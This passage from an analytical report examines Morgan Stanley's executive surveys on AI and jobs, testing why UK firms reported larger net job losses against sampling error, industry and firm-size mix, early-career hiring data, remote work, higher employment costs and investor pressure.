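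Firms in countries with larger productivity gains did not report larger job losses. Australian firms reported the largest productivity gains and a small net job loss, while German firms reported the smallest gains and a larger job loss. Five countries are too few to establish a pattern, but the results do not support the idea that UK firms lost the most jobs because they benefited most from AI.

Several accounts concluded that British and American firms got the same benefit from AI but used it differently. eWeek wrote that American firms, unlike British ones, used their gains to expand hiring. HRreview suggested that British firms were mainly using AI to produce more with their existing staff.

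The numbers fit this account poorly if productivity means output per worker. AI would then have raised output by 2.6% at the British firms, where productivity rose by 11.5% and the workforce shrank by 8% (1.115 × 0.92 = 1.026). At the American firms, where productivity rose by 10.8% and the workforce grew by 2%, it would have raised output by 13% (1.108 × 1.02 = 1.130), about five times as much.

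A 13% productivity increase in one year from AI alone would be extraordinary for supermarkets, property companies and carmakers. Executives may have been thinking of the time staff saved on particular tasks, which can be large even when a firm's total output barely changes. Morgan Stanley's article calls the measure "net productivity" but does not define it. Without a definition, similar percentages in two countries are weak evidence that their firms benefited equally.

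### How reliable the ranking is

Sampling error could change the order of the countries. The illustration below uses the same assumptions as the earlier UK estimate: 187 randomly chosen firms in each country and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between firms.

A gap between two countries is less certain than either country's own result, because both samples can be off. The margin of error for the gap, at the usual 95% level, is

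1.96 × √(20²/187 + 20²/187) ≈ 4 points.

The UK's net job loss was one percentage point larger than Japan's. If the margin of error on that difference is four points, the true UK loss could be anywhere from three points smaller than Japan's to five points larger. Even if the two countries had identical losses, nearly two-thirds of such surveys would show a gap of at least one point in either direction. On these assumptions, the survey is not precise enough to establish which country had the larger loss.

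The four-point gap with Germany is borderline because it is about the same size as the margin of error. The six-point gap with Australia is unlikely to be due to chance, if Anghel's figure is right. The ten-point gap with the United States clearly exceeds the margin.

These conclusions depend on the assumed spread between firms. With a spread of 10 points, the margin would fall to two points, and the UK would be clearly worse than Germany but still not distinguishable from Japan. With a spread of 30 points, the margin would be six points, and only the gap with the United States would be clear. Chance could plausibly explain that gap too only if the spread were almost 50 points.

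The claim that the UK did worse than the average of the other four countries is safer than the claim that it did worst of the five. Those four countries together would have 748 firms, so their average is more precise than any single country's result. The UK's loss was 5.25 points larger than that average, with a margin of error of about three points.

The country that ranks last is also more likely than the others to have a sample that overstates its job losses by chance. If the UK and Japan had the same true loss, the one whose sample happened to include more firms with heavy cuts would rank last. The true UK loss may therefore be somewhat smaller than 8%, and closer to the other countries' results.

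The calculation does not account for differences in which firms took part. Net job losses varied a lot by industry and company size, and Morgan Stanley has not said whether each national sample had the same mix. For example, firms in one industry might lose 10% of their jobs in every country while all other firms lose 2%. A country where that industry makes up 40% of the sample would then show a loss of 5.2%, and one where it makes up 10% would show 2.8%. The 2.4-point gap would come entirely from the mix of firms sampled.

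Executives in different countries may also judge the cause of a job loss differently. A British manager whose wage bill had just gone up might attribute a cut to AI when an American manager would attribute it to ordinary cost control, or the reverse. More interviews would reduce the sampling error but not this difference in judgment.

The UK did worse than average in the second survey, which is some further evidence that the 8% was not just due to chance, though Pound Sterling Live puts the gap at only one point.

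## Results by industry and company size, and the second survey

Net job change in the first survey varied at least as much by industry and company size as by country. The best and worst countries were 10 percentage points apart. Car companies and real estate companies were 11 points apart, and the smallest firms were 19 points ahead of those with 501 to 1,000 employees.

### Results by industry

Morgan Stanley reported in February that car companies across the five countries lost a net 10% of their jobs, the most of any industry, while real estate companies gained 1%. Fletcher gave separate results for Europe (the UK and Germany combined). European car companies lost 13% and transport companies lost 3%. The other three industries (retail, real estate and health care) each lost about 6% to 7%.

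Searches of public sources found no industry results for the UK alone, so it is unclear which industries contributed most to the British 8%. Car companies alone probably don't account for it. If British car companies lost 13% of their jobs and made up a fifth of the British sample, the other four industries would still have lost an average of 6.75%.

The gap between Europe and the other countries is much wider in real estate than in cars. If each country counted equally, real estate companies in the United States, Japan and Australia must have gained about 6% for the industry to gain 1% overall, while car companies there must have lost about 8%. Europe therefore did worse by about 5 points in cars and more than 12 in real estate. The groups are small, though. With 75 randomly chosen European firms per industry and the 20-point spread between firms assumed earlier, each European result would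 have a margin of error of about 4.5 points.

Executives reported the largest productivity gains from AI in health care and the smallest in real estate. Real estate lost few jobs, perhaps because AI changed little there. Productivity explains less well what happened in the car industry, which had the largest job loss but not the largest productivity gain.

Productivity gains also varied too little across industries to explain the job results. Across the ten industry groups in the two surveys, the average gain ranged from 8.2% to 12.3%, according to the Morgan Stanley Institute for Sustainable Investing. Gains varied more among individual firms. In the first survey, nearly half reported a gain of 1% to 10%, about a third reported 11% to 20%, and 14% reported more than 20%.

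The bank's 2025 forecast was a poor guide to which industries would lose jobs. Fortune reported that it ranked real estate and transport above cars, yet real estate companies added jobs and transport had the smallest loss in Europe. The forecast assumed full adoption of AI, so the ranking could still prove right later. In the survey year, something other than AI's potential value seems to have affected the car industry.

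### How weak car sales can look like an AI effect

Fletcher said the European car figures could reflect "persistent sales weakness" as well as cost cutting driven by AI.

Suppose a company that makes car parts has 1,000 employees and its orders fall by 10%. It would normally cut 100 jobs. The same year, it installs software that plans production and answers routine messages from suppliers, which lets it cut another 30. The company has lost 130 jobs, or 13% of its workforce, but only 3 percentage points of that are due to AI. An executive who thinks of the whole reorganisation as an AI project could report all 130 as jobs lost to AI.

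The causes can also be harder to separate. The company might have had the software for two years but kept the 30 employees until falling orders forced it to save money. It would then have cut the jobs because of the slump, but it could only have managed without those employees because it had the software. It would be reasonable to attribute the job losses to either AI or weak sales.

The kinds of work that AI improved are another reason to doubt that it caused the whole loss. The Institute names customer service, marketing, operations and supply chains, sales and human resources as common areas of improvement in both surveys. Many of these are office jobs, while much of a carmaker's workforce is in factories. If a third of the staff worked in offices and AI affected only them, a 13% loss across the company would mean losing 39% of office jobs in a year. That share would be lower if AI in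 operations also reduced factory jobs, which it could have done.

A later survey of the same companies could help show whether the slump or AI caused the job losses. If sales recovered and the companies refilled the posts, the slump would have been the main cause. If they sold as many cars as before with fewer people, AI would be a more likely explanation. Morgan Stanley's second survey left out the car industry, so it can't be used to check this.

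### Results by company size

Firms with fewer than about 50 employees reported a net job gain of 4%, while those with 501 to 1,000 reported a net loss of 15%, the largest of any size group. Losses did not rise steadily with size, because the groups went up to more than 10,000 employees and firms with more than 1,000 must have lost less than 15%. Morgan Stanley's statement that job cuts were "more pronounced in larger corporations" is therefore only partly right.

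One possible reason for the difference is that a firm with 750 employees may have a team doing similar clerical work, and can leave several posts empty when software takes over part of it. A firm with 15 employees may have one person who does the accounts, orders supplies and answers the phone, and it would still need that person if software did a third of the job.

Percentages are also volatile at small firms. One new employee is a 10% gain at a firm of ten but 0.1% at a firm of 1,000. If one in five ten-person firms hired one person because of AI and the rest stayed the same size, the group would show a 2% gain. A few hires could therefore produce much of the 4%, though averaging over many firms would reduce some of the noise.

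A different mix of sizes in each country's sample could therefore affect the British result. To see how much, imagine that every firm belonged to one of the two size groups with published results, and that firms of the same size behaved identically in every country. If *s* is the share of small firms in a country's sample, its net change in percentage points would be

4*s* − 15(1 − *s*) = 19*s* − 15.

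A sample with 58% small firms would show a net loss of 4%, the all-country average, and one with 37% would show a loss of 8%, the British figure. That 21-point difference in the share of small firms would be enough to make the UK's net loss look twice the average, even if British firms had done nothing different.

The same explanation works badly for the gap with the United States. Small firms would have to make up 89% of the American sample to produce its net gain of 2%, against 37% in the UK, and a survey organiser would probably notice so large an imbalance. The calculation also uses the two most extreme published results. The other size groups presumably fall between them, so real differences in the mix would have a smaller effect.

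Conversely, if many of the small firms surveyed were American, some of the apparent advantage of being small could come from being American. Separating the two would require results for each size group within each country. An even split of 935 interviews across five countries and six size groups would leave only about 31 in each combination, with a margin of error of about 7 points under the earlier assumptions. Statisticians can avoid splitting the sample this finely by estimating the effects of country, size and industry together, but Morgan Stanley has not published such an analysis.

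AlphaWise could have prevented the problem by setting quotas so that every country's sample had the same mix of small, medium and large firms. It is unknown whether it did this.

### The second survey

The 808 interviews in April 2026 covered banks, software and services companies, technology hardware makers, semiconductor companies and professional services firms. Pound Sterling Live is the only public source found for the job results.

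| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 935 (October 2025) | 808 (April 2026) |
| Jobs eliminated | 11% | 12% |
| Jobs not backfilled | 12% | 15% |
| AI-related new hires | 18% | 22% |
| Net change, all countries | −4% | −5% |
| Net change, UK | −8% | −6% |
| Net change, Germany | −4% | +1% |
| Average productivity gain | 11.5% | 9.6% |

Firms in the second survey both lost and added more jobs because of AI than those in the first. The extra hiring is unsurprising because three of the five industries supply AI or the equipment it runs on. A semiconductor company would hire engineers to meet demand for AI chips even if its own staff never used AI, while a supermarket has no equivalent source of new jobs. If executives counted such hires, the second survey mixes the effect of using AI with the effect of selling it, and the loss from using it alone would be larger than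 5%.

No public account gives the job results by industry, so it is not clear whether hiring at technology companies offset heavier losses at banks. In May, Morgan Stanley doubled its forecast for job losses at European banks, saying they could shed 20% of their jobs, according to The Next Web's *Morgan Stanley doubles its forecast*. The article cites the Dutch bank ABN Amro, which plans to cut about 20% of its full-time staff by 2028, mainly through automation, and HSBC, which has committed to cutting around 20,000 jobs as AI takes over back-office work. These figures are forecasts and plans covering several years, not counts of jobs already lost.

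British firms reported the highest productivity gain of the five countries, at 10.3%. That was only 0.7 percentage points above the average, so it does little to explain why they lost more jobs.

The UK's net loss of 6% was worse than the five-country average of 5%, but probably not the worst of the five. Because Germany had a gain, the United States, Japan and Australia must have averaged a loss of about 6.7% if the countries counted equally, so at least one of them would have done worse than the UK. If the United States had repeated its earlier gain of 2%, Japan and Australia would have had to average a loss of 11%. Rounding or a small German sample could still mean that the UK did worst. Morgan Stanley says only that the UK "remains among the most impacted in terms of net job losses".

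### Why 8% and then 6% is not a trend

The two surveys' figures cover different industries, so the smaller British loss in the second does not necessarily mean that AI's effect on jobs was fading. The table below shows how the loss could have grown in every industry and still produced these two results.

| UK firms | Year to October 2025 | Year to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Retail, real estate, transport, health care and cars | −8% (survey) | −10% (invented) |
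| Banks, technology and professional services | −4% (invented) | −6% (survey) |

In this example, losses rise by two points in both groups of industries, but someone who saw only the survey results would think losses had fallen by two points. With other invented numbers, losses would really fall, and the surveys don't show which case is true.

The two periods also overlap by about six months, from April to October 2025. Even if AlphaWise had interviewed the same firms twice, many of the same lost jobs would have counted in both results.

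A change of two points could easily be chance as well. If the second survey's firms were split equally among countries, about 162 were British, compared with 187 in the first survey. With the same assumed spread between firms, the margin of error on the change is about 4 points. The rise in the all-country loss from 4% to 5% could also be chance, so it doesn't establish that the effect was growing.

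The second survey is more useful as a check on whether British firms in general report net losses. With 162 firms, a 6% loss would have a margin of error of about 3 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Two samples with no industries in common both showed a clear net loss, which makes the 8% less likely to be peculiar to car companies or shops.

The second survey is much weaker evidence than the first that the UK does worse than other countries. In the first survey, the British loss was 5.25 points larger than the average loss in the other four countries. In the second, the difference was about 1.25 points, well within a margin of error of 3.4.

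The second survey gave more support to the comparison with Germany. British firms did 4 points worse than German firms in October and 7 points worse in April. The average gap is 5.5 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points when the two samples are combined. A gap between the two countries therefore looks real, at least in what executives report.

Surveying new firms and industries cannot correct faults that the two surveys share. The same unit ran both surveys online in the same five countries. If British executives are quicker than German ones to blame AI, or if one country's samples contained more impostors, the gap could appear in both surveys.

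### Later evidence from Morgan Stanley

Searches found no third round of the survey by early December 2026, but Morgan Stanley published a related analysis of American data in November, described in 智通财经's Chinese financial news story *AI是引擎还是杀手？* ("Is AI an engine or a killer?", 2026). The bank compared output and employment in industries with different levels of exposure to AI instead of asking executives.

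Output per worker in the United States rose by 2.4% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, about twice its average rate over the previous two decades. Twelve industries with high exposure to AI contributed 2.0 percentage points of the increase. The bank still attributed the improvement mostly to investment in AI infrastructure rather than to companies reorganising their work. In the surveys, by contrast, executives said using AI had raised productivity at their own firms by around 10%.

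Employment in the highly exposed industries had started to fall. The bank judged that AI had probably caused job cuts in data processing, software, commercial banking and mortgage lending, which overlap with the industries in the second survey. It was less willing to blame AI for cuts in private education and company management, where tighter regulation or a shrinking young population could be responsible. Computer manufacturers were hiring faster even though their output was falling.

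In its November analysis, the bank regarded job replacement as a minor influence on American productivity, visible in one or two industries but not across the economy. This is compatible with a 5% loss in the second survey, because the analysis covered whole industries and the survey covered selected firms. The analysis used only American data, so it cannot directly confirm or contradict the British figures.

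## Early-career jobs

In both Morgan Stanley surveys, job losses were heaviest among people with less than ten years' experience. The public accounts differ on which people within that group were most affected. None gives a percentage for any group, so it is unclear how much heavier the losses were among junior staff than among senior staff.

| Survey | Who lost most | What else firms said |
|---|---|---|
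| First, UK | Jobs requiring 2–5 years' experience | |
| First, all countries | People with no previous experience | People with 2–10 years were the most often retrained or moved |
| Second | People with less than 10 years' experience | People with 2–10 years would be the most attractive hires over the next year |

The British result comes from Bloomberg's story in Insurance Journal, the all-country result from Morgan Stanley's February article, and the second survey's results from Pound Sterling Live.

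### Do the results fit together?

The two results from the first survey can both be right, because the UK is only one of the five countries. For example, British firms might have cut 13% of jobs requiring two to five years' experience and 10% of jobs requiring none, while firms in the other four countries cut 11% and 14% respectively. The averages for all five countries would then be about 11% and 13%, so jobs requiring no experience would have been cut most overall.

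The British ranking could also be due to chance. If 187 British executives each named the group they had cut most, and 35% chose workers with two to five years' experience while 30% chose those with none, the five-point lead would have a margin of error of more than 11 points.

Morgan Stanley uses "early-career" for people with no previous experience, whereas Bloomberg uses it for jobs requiring two to five years of experience. A job's requirements can also differ from its holder's experience, since someone who has worked for three years may still be in a job that required none.

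If British firms really did cut most among jobs requiring two to five years of experience, the risk extended beyond beginners to some people who had already been trained and started to move up.

In the second survey, people with two to ten years' experience belonged both to the group that had lost the most jobs in the past year and to the group that employers most wanted to hire in the next. According to Pound Sterling Live, firms were giving priority to mid-level workers who could supervise AI systems or integrate them into the business. For example, a software company could leave five testing jobs empty and then look for two people with six years' experience to check code written by AI.

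Pound Sterling Live also calls graduate hiring "relatively resilient at around 40%" but doesn't explain what the 40% measures. It could be the share of firms that planned to hire graduates or the share of new hires who would be graduates.

### Retraining

Firms in the first survey retrained 27% of their employees over the year. At a firm with 200 staff, that would be 54 people, compared with 46 jobs eliminated or left unfilled at the all-country rates. Morgan Stanley gives no separate figure for the UK.

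The bank does not define retraining, which could mean anything from a one-hour chatbot course to six months learning a different job. It also does not say that all of the retraining was because of AI. The 27% figure is therefore weak evidence that firms were finding new work for people whose jobs had gone.

High rates of retraining among people with two to ten years' experience are compatible with heavy cuts in Britain to jobs requiring two to five years. A firm can retrain someone whose job it eliminates, but when it leaves a trainee post unfilled, there is nobody to retrain.

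Other employers also seem to prefer retraining staff to dismissing them. In *Generative AI*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Egan (2026) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey in which most firms using AI were retraining staff rather than cutting them.

### How AI could reduce junior jobs

In Egan's example from finance, AI can help automate data collection and reporting, which make up a large part of a junior analyst's job. A senior portfolio manager might use the same technology to scan market sentiment or simulate risks, but still has to decide what to buy.

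If five junior analysts each spend 40% of their time on work that AI can take over, three people could do the remaining work. The firm can wait for two analysts to leave and not replace them. Pound Sterling Live says firms were increasingly doing this with junior roles.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) suggest in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* that AI may be better at replacing codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, than tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice. This would make junior staff more vulnerable, because new graduates have mostly codified knowledge.

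The effect on senior jobs would come later. Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, told Singh (2026), in *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, that young people have traditionally become experts by doing tedious work for modest pay, and that if AI does that work, "that pipeline dries up". Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has also warned that AI could affect the supply of people able to move into senior roles, according to Insurance Journal.

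A firm that recruits ten graduates a year and keeps half of them for five years gets five experienced people from each intake. If it cuts the intake to six, it will get three and have to hire the other two from competitors. That works for one firm, but not if its competitors have made the same cut. The preference in the second survey for people with two to ten years' experience could be an early sign of this problem, since each employer saves money by letting another do the training.

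AI could also make it easier for beginners to compete. Klein Teeselink and Dan Carey have studied whether AI can do the easy or the difficult parts of a job. When it does the difficult parts, more people can do what remains, and pay should fall. When it does the easy parts, the remaining work requires more expertise, and fewer people qualify. Early evidence supports this distinction, as salaries have risen in jobs where AI can do the easier tasks, compared with jobs where it can do the same number of harder ones. Junior staff would suffer most in jobs where AI can do the easier tasks, but not all jobs are like this.

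Firms may also stop hiring before AI has replaced anyone. Klein Teeselink told Singh that his own British results "could all just reflect uncertainty", because employers do not know whether they will need the staff in a few years. McKinsey's *Not yet productive, already disruptive*, an analysis of the British market in 2025, also found that companies were pausing recruitment because they expected productivity gains, though most of these had not arrived. If this explains many of the unfilled posts in Morgan Stanley's surveys, firms could fill them again should AI prove less useful than they expect.

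### American payroll data

The best-known evidence on young workers comes from a US study that Brynjolfsson and colleagues published in August 2025 and updated a year later. They use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms, to follow between 3.5 million and 5 million employees a month at the same set of firms. Unlike Morgan Stanley, they do not ask anyone why a job disappeared.

They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do, and compare employment in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, with employment in June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people who worked in the exposed occupations in 2022, there were 89 in 2026. There would have been 110 if employment had grown as fast as in the other occupations, so the shortfall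 is 19% (1 − 89/110).

On the new measure, the shortfall has grown by 4 points in about a year, from 15% in July 2025. The 2025 version of the study reported 13% and a later one 16%, but those figures can't be compared directly with the new one because they came from a different calculation that adjusted for events at individual firms.

Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall. The gap among the young opened because firms hired fewer of them, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, and young people's employment did not show the same decline in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work. The account of junior tasks would predict all of these findings.

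Total employment at the firms in the study still rose by about 6%, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses from AI. The number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by only 2%, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the decline in more exposed ones. This is compatible with the 2% net job gain that American firms reported to Morgan Stanley, since a country can gain jobs overall while employing fewer young people in some occupations.

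Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Employment in the more and less exposed occupations had already moved differently before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but adjusting for how many workers in each occupation have degrees halves the difference to about 9 points. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be affecting them because it can do graduate work.

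The study cannot show whether beginners or people with two to five years' experience are worse off, because its group of workers aged 22 to 25 includes both. The gap for those aged 26 to 30 was about 5 points and could be due to chance, which suggests the effect fades early. The sample also has too few retail workers to be a good guide to that industry, one of the five in Morgan Stanley's first survey.

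### Evidence from British firms

Klein Teeselink (2025), in *Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes*, applied a similar method to British firms, using data from 2021 to 2025. He measured each firm's exposure to AI by averaging, across its staff, existing estimates of the share of each occupation's tasks that AI could do in half the usual time. He then compared highly exposed firms with less exposed ones before and after ChatGPT's release. The two groups had followed similar trends until then, which makes it more plausible that AI caused the later difference.

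Vickers reports in *Is The UK Jobs Market Ready For AI's 'Transitionary Shocks'* that employment fell by 4.5% at firms highly exposed to AI, almost entirely because of a 5.8% fall in junior positions. These firms also became 16.3 percentage points less likely to advertise a new vacancy. Listings for software engineers and data analysts declined most, while those for sales representatives and other customer-facing jobs rose slightly.

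Klein Teeselink's study found an effect in the same direction as Morgan Stanley's finding on early-career jobs, but it does not confirm the 8% figure. He measured an effect that built up over almost three years, while the executives Morgan Stanley surveyed described a single year. He also classified firms by the kind of work their staff do, so a firm he counted as highly exposed to AI may not have used it at all.

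Klein Teeselink told Singh that the effects were concentrated in high-wage industries and occupations, and that in low-wage industries exposed and less exposed firms behaved alike even after ChatGPT's release. Morgan Stanley's first survey covered supermarkets and transport companies, which employ many low-paid people. His results are a better fit for the banks, software companies and professional services firms in the second survey.

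Other British data make it less clear that AI has hurt junior staff more than everyone else. *Entry-level hiring in the UK*, a brief by LinkedIn and the AI & the Future of Work Unit published on the government's website, reports that British hiring in April 2026 was 14% lower than a year earlier, and that entry-level hiring fell broadly in line with the wider market. But the differences between entry-level occupations look more like an effect of AI. Hiring of accountants, graphic designers and software engineers fell by 27% to 29%, while sales and customer-facing roles grew, as they did in Klein Teeselink's study.

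McKinsey found that adverts for occupations typical of young graduates had fallen by 33% since spring 2022, the same as for occupations typical of older graduates. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a similar finding by Iscenko and Millet that adverts for junior and senior roles in highly exposed occupations declined roughly in parallel. But adverts do not show whom firms hire. McKinsey notes that employers often prefer the more experienced candidate, so young people could lose out even if adverts fell equally for both groups.

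### Remote work

*The Broken Ladder*, a study by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler summarised by the University of Warwick (2026), offers a different explanation. Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million employer-employee matches and 407 million job adverts in the UK, the United States, Canada and Australia. In all four countries, early-career workers' share of new hires was 8% to 11% lower in 2025 than in 2019.

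The occupations most exposed to AI are often those that moved furthest towards remote work after the pandemic, so an effect of remote work could be mistaken for an effect of AI in a study that considers only AI. When Lambert and Schindler included both, remote work still predicted the fall in junior hiring, and the effect of AI largely disappeared. Employers may be less keen to hire beginners when fewer colleagues are in the office to train them.

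Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation on their American data, using Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations shrank only from 18 points to 15. But Lambert and Schindler studied the junior share of new hires from 2017, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied the number of young people employed after November 2022. Neither team's results rule out that remote work explains much of the earlier decline and AI more of the later one.

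Remote work is a less convincing explanation for the job losses in Morgan Stanley's first survey, because shop staff, drivers and car workers cannot do their jobs from home. It could still explain losses among their employers' office staff.

### Youth unemployment and the cost of hiring young people

When Bloomberg reported the 8% figure in January 2026, it put youth unemployment at 13.7% for the three months to November 2025, the highest since 2020. That rate probably covers people aged 18 to 24. For those aged 16 to 24, McKinsey puts the rate at already 14.3% in the three months to April 2025, and Elton (2026), in *Youth unemployment soars. How to get young people into work*, reports 16.1% from official figures published in February 2026.

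The rate has since fallen slightly. Pertemps' *Unemployment Levels Creep Up Again While Private Sector Wage Growth Falls* puts it below 16% in the quarter to August 2026, and the next update shows a further fall. Comparing these figures with Bloomberg's 13.7% would wrongly suggest a large rise during 2026.

A wider measure also includes young people who are not looking for work. Business Quarter's *Youth employment challenges persist despite quarterly improvement* (2026) reports that 959,000 people aged 16 to 24 were not in education, employment or training, according to official figures published in November.

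AI is only one possible reason. Youth unemployment usually rises faster than the overall rate when the economy weakens, because firms stop hiring before they dismiss staff, and most people looking for a first job are young. Recent rises in the minimum wage and in employers' national insurance, a payroll tax, have also made low-paid staff, many of them young, more expensive. Fletcher said higher labour costs and youth unemployment might be amplifying the British result.

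The costs affect graduates too. McKinsey reports that in the 2021 census for England and Wales, nearly 30% of graduates aged 24 or under worked in low-skilled jobs, such as shop and bar work. AI can do little of the work in most of these jobs because they need physical dexterity or contact with customers. Vacancies for them still fell more than vacancies for jobs that older people usually do, which McKinsey attributes to weak consumer demand and employment costs. Employment in hospitality and retail fell by another 140,000 in the year to autumn 2026, according to Vigar's *Labour Market Briefing* (2026).

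Higher wage costs do not explain the whole pattern. They should matter most in low-paid work, but Klein Teeselink found that the decline at exposed British firms was in high-paid work, where the minimum wage has little direct effect. Egan concludes that AI is probably "an amplifier rather than the sole driver" of weak youth employment.

Higher employment costs are harder to dismiss as an explanation for the early-career job losses in Morgan Stanley's first survey. Wages and payroll tax for junior staff had just gone up when a supermarket stopped replacing them in 2025, and it may have installed self-service or scheduling software partly for that reason. As with weak car sales, an executive could attribute the lost posts to AI when higher costs were the main reason.

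## Why the UK figure may be worse than others

British firms had a larger net loss than average because AI led them to hire fewer people, though their total job losses were typical. Higher employment costs come closest to explaining this weak hiring and why firms in Germany did better in both surveys.

### Higher employment costs

Staff became more expensive in April 2025, halfway through the survey year. The rate of employers' national insurance rose from 13.8% to 15%, and employers began paying it on earnings above £5,000 a year instead of £9,100, according to the Bank of England's *Latest results from the Decision Maker Panel survey* (2025). The Low Pay Commission's *The National Minimum Wage in 2025* (2025) reports that the National Living Wage, the minimum wage for people aged 21 and over, rose by 77p (6.7%) to £12.21 an hour in the same month.

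The two changes affected low-paid jobs far more than well-paid ones. The table assumes a 37.5-hour week and no change in the higher salary, and leaves out pensions and tax reliefs.

| Yearly cost of one employee | Before April 2025 | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time on the National Living Wage | £24,131 | £26,631 | 10.4% |
| Salary of £50,000 | £55,644 | £56,750 | 2.0% |

The government gave small employers some protection. According to the official notes to the *National Insurance Contributions (Secondary Class 1 Contributions) Act 2025* (2025), it raised the Employment Allowance, which reduces an employer's bill, to £10,500 and expected more than half of employers to see no overall change.

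Higher costs should weaken hiring of every kind, especially in low-paid industries such as retail, and hiring did weaken. The CIPD, the professional body for human resources, found in summer 2025 that 57% of private-sector employers planned to recruit in the next three months, down from 65% the previous autumn and the lowest share on record outside the pandemic (CIPD, 2025).

Firms accounting for 44% of the Bank of England's panel said they had reduced staff because of the national insurance rise. Their employment fell by 4.5% in the year to November 2025, while employment at the other firms grew by 2.1%. That 6.6-point gap was up from 2.9 points a year earlier. If the tax rise caused all of the 3.7-point increase, it removed about 1.6% of jobs across the panel (3.7 × 0.44).

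The estimated effect of 1.6% is less than half of the four-point difference between the UK's net loss and the all-country average. The effect was probably larger in Morgan Stanley's first survey, which included supermarkets and transport companies. But firms that cut staff may also have had other problems, in which case the estimate is too high.

Higher costs can also lead a firm to use AI. Suppose a retailer could pay £25,500 a year for software that does the work of one employee on the minimum wage. The table shows that the software would have cost more than the employee before April 2025 and less afterwards. An executive could correctly report that AI had replaced the employee, even though the firm would have kept the employee if costs had not risen.

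Justin Moy, who runs a mortgage broker in Chelmsford, told Bloomberg that staff costs were driving smaller businesses to use AI and outsourcing, according to Insurance Journal. In a September 2025 survey by the Institute of Directors, half of the directors whose national insurance bills had risen said they had reduced employment, and 28% said they were trying to raise productivity.

The second survey partly tests whether higher costs are the main reason for the UK's position, because it covered banks, software companies and professional services firms, which employ fewer people on the minimum wage. If so, British firms should have been closer to the average in that survey, and they were, with a net loss one point worse than average compared with four points in the first. But their gap with German firms widened from four points to seven, which higher costs do not explain. Both comparisons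 have wide margins of error.

### A weak economy

Executives may have attributed to AI some cuts they would have made anyway. The forecasting firm Oxford Economics made this case for firms in general in *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026), published on 7 January, a week before Morgan Stanley's report. It concluded that firms did not appear to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale, and that they cited ordinary reasons for layoffs far more often than AI.

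The figures behind this come from the United States, where employers attributed 55,000 job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2025, or 4.5% of all cuts, and 245,000 to market and economic conditions, Fortune (2026) reported. Oxford Economics suspected that some firms were "trying to dress up layoffs as a good news story" when the real reason was, for example, that they had hired too many people.

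Oxford Economics also argued that if AI were replacing labour at scale, productivity should be accelerating, because firms would be producing as much with fewer people. *Why AI's Jobs Disruption Is More Nuanced Than Feared*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that productivity had instead been "weak and volatile" in the United States, Japan, the eurozone and the UK. It also raises the possibility that firms are moving money from wages to technology. In that case, people would lose their jobs because of AI without AI taking over their work.

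This evidence weakens claims about whole economies more than it weakens Morgan Stanley's survey. Experienced AI users in a few industries could become much more productive without visibly changing a national average. Layoff announcements leave out jobs that firms do not refill, which made up about half of the survey's losses. Companies also have less reason to impress investors in a survey that does not publish individual answers, though their executives can still be mistaken about what caused the job losses.

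British employers had other reasons to cut back. Vacancies fell 43% between spring 2022 and spring 2025, which McKinsey attributes largely to higher interest rates, cautious households, tight public finances, geopolitical uncertainty and rising employment costs.

If executives were blaming AI for the effects of a slump, British firms should have reported unusually large job losses, but they did not. A weak economy could still explain their low hiring, because a firm with flat sales has little reason to expand even when AI makes its staff more productive. That explanation requires demand to have been weaker for the British firms than for the German ones, which hired the most. Public reports on the survey include no sales figures to check this.

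### Faster or more cost-focused adoption

Morgan Stanley's European strategists suggested that AI was spreading faster and that companies were focusing more on productivity, particularly in software and banking. Pound Sterling Live presents this as their explanation for the UK's slight lead in productivity gains in the second survey, so they may not have meant it to explain the job losses.

Faster AI adoption is a poor explanation for the UK's 8% net job loss. It should have produced larger productivity gains and more lost jobs than in other countries, but British firms were close to average on both in the first survey.

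A greater focus on costs among UK firms would better explain the figure. A supermarket that uses AI to reduce its wage bill has no need to hire, while one that uses it to win customers may need more drivers and warehouse staff. According to Fletcher, American executives most often said they used AI to raise productivity, personalise dealings with customers and get insights from data faster. She did not give a list for the UK. If British executives mentioned customers less often than American ones, that would be direct evidence for this explanation.

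### Pressure from investors and boards

Investors may also have encouraged firms to cut jobs. Fletcher said that the 20% of European companies that reduced headcount the most had outperformed those hiring more actively, and took this as a sign that investors were rewarding efficiency.

The share prices alone do not establish this. If a company automates a warehouse and its profits rise, its shares may go up because of the profits, even if investors have no view on its headcount. The comparison also covers Europe as a whole, so it cannot explain why British firms did worse than German ones.

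The first survey found the heaviest losses at firms with 501 to 1,000 employees, not at the largest ones, though stock market pressure should matter most at large companies because few small firms have publicly traded shares. The American firms in the survey added jobs even though American companies also had demanding investors. Morgan Stanley's strategists had raised their forecasts for S&P 500 profit margin growth by 0.4 percentage points for 2026 and 0.6 for 2027.

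Rebecca Hinds, head of the Work AI Institute at Glean, which sells AI software to employers, told ITPro that UK boardrooms seemed especially prone to "cutting first and measuring later". She suggested that this might be due to shareholder pressure, demands for savings after a period of economic uncertainty and a political preference for smaller workforces.

Some evidence supports the idea that firms cut jobs early. Forrester, a market research firm, uses the term "AI-washing" to include layoffs made in premature anticipation of AI's benefits, according to another article in Fortune (2026). McKinsey reported in 2025 that only about 20% of businesses worldwide had seen a tangible effect on earnings from AI. It also found that 90% of the more powerful uses of AI, which automate a whole business process, were still at the pilot stage.

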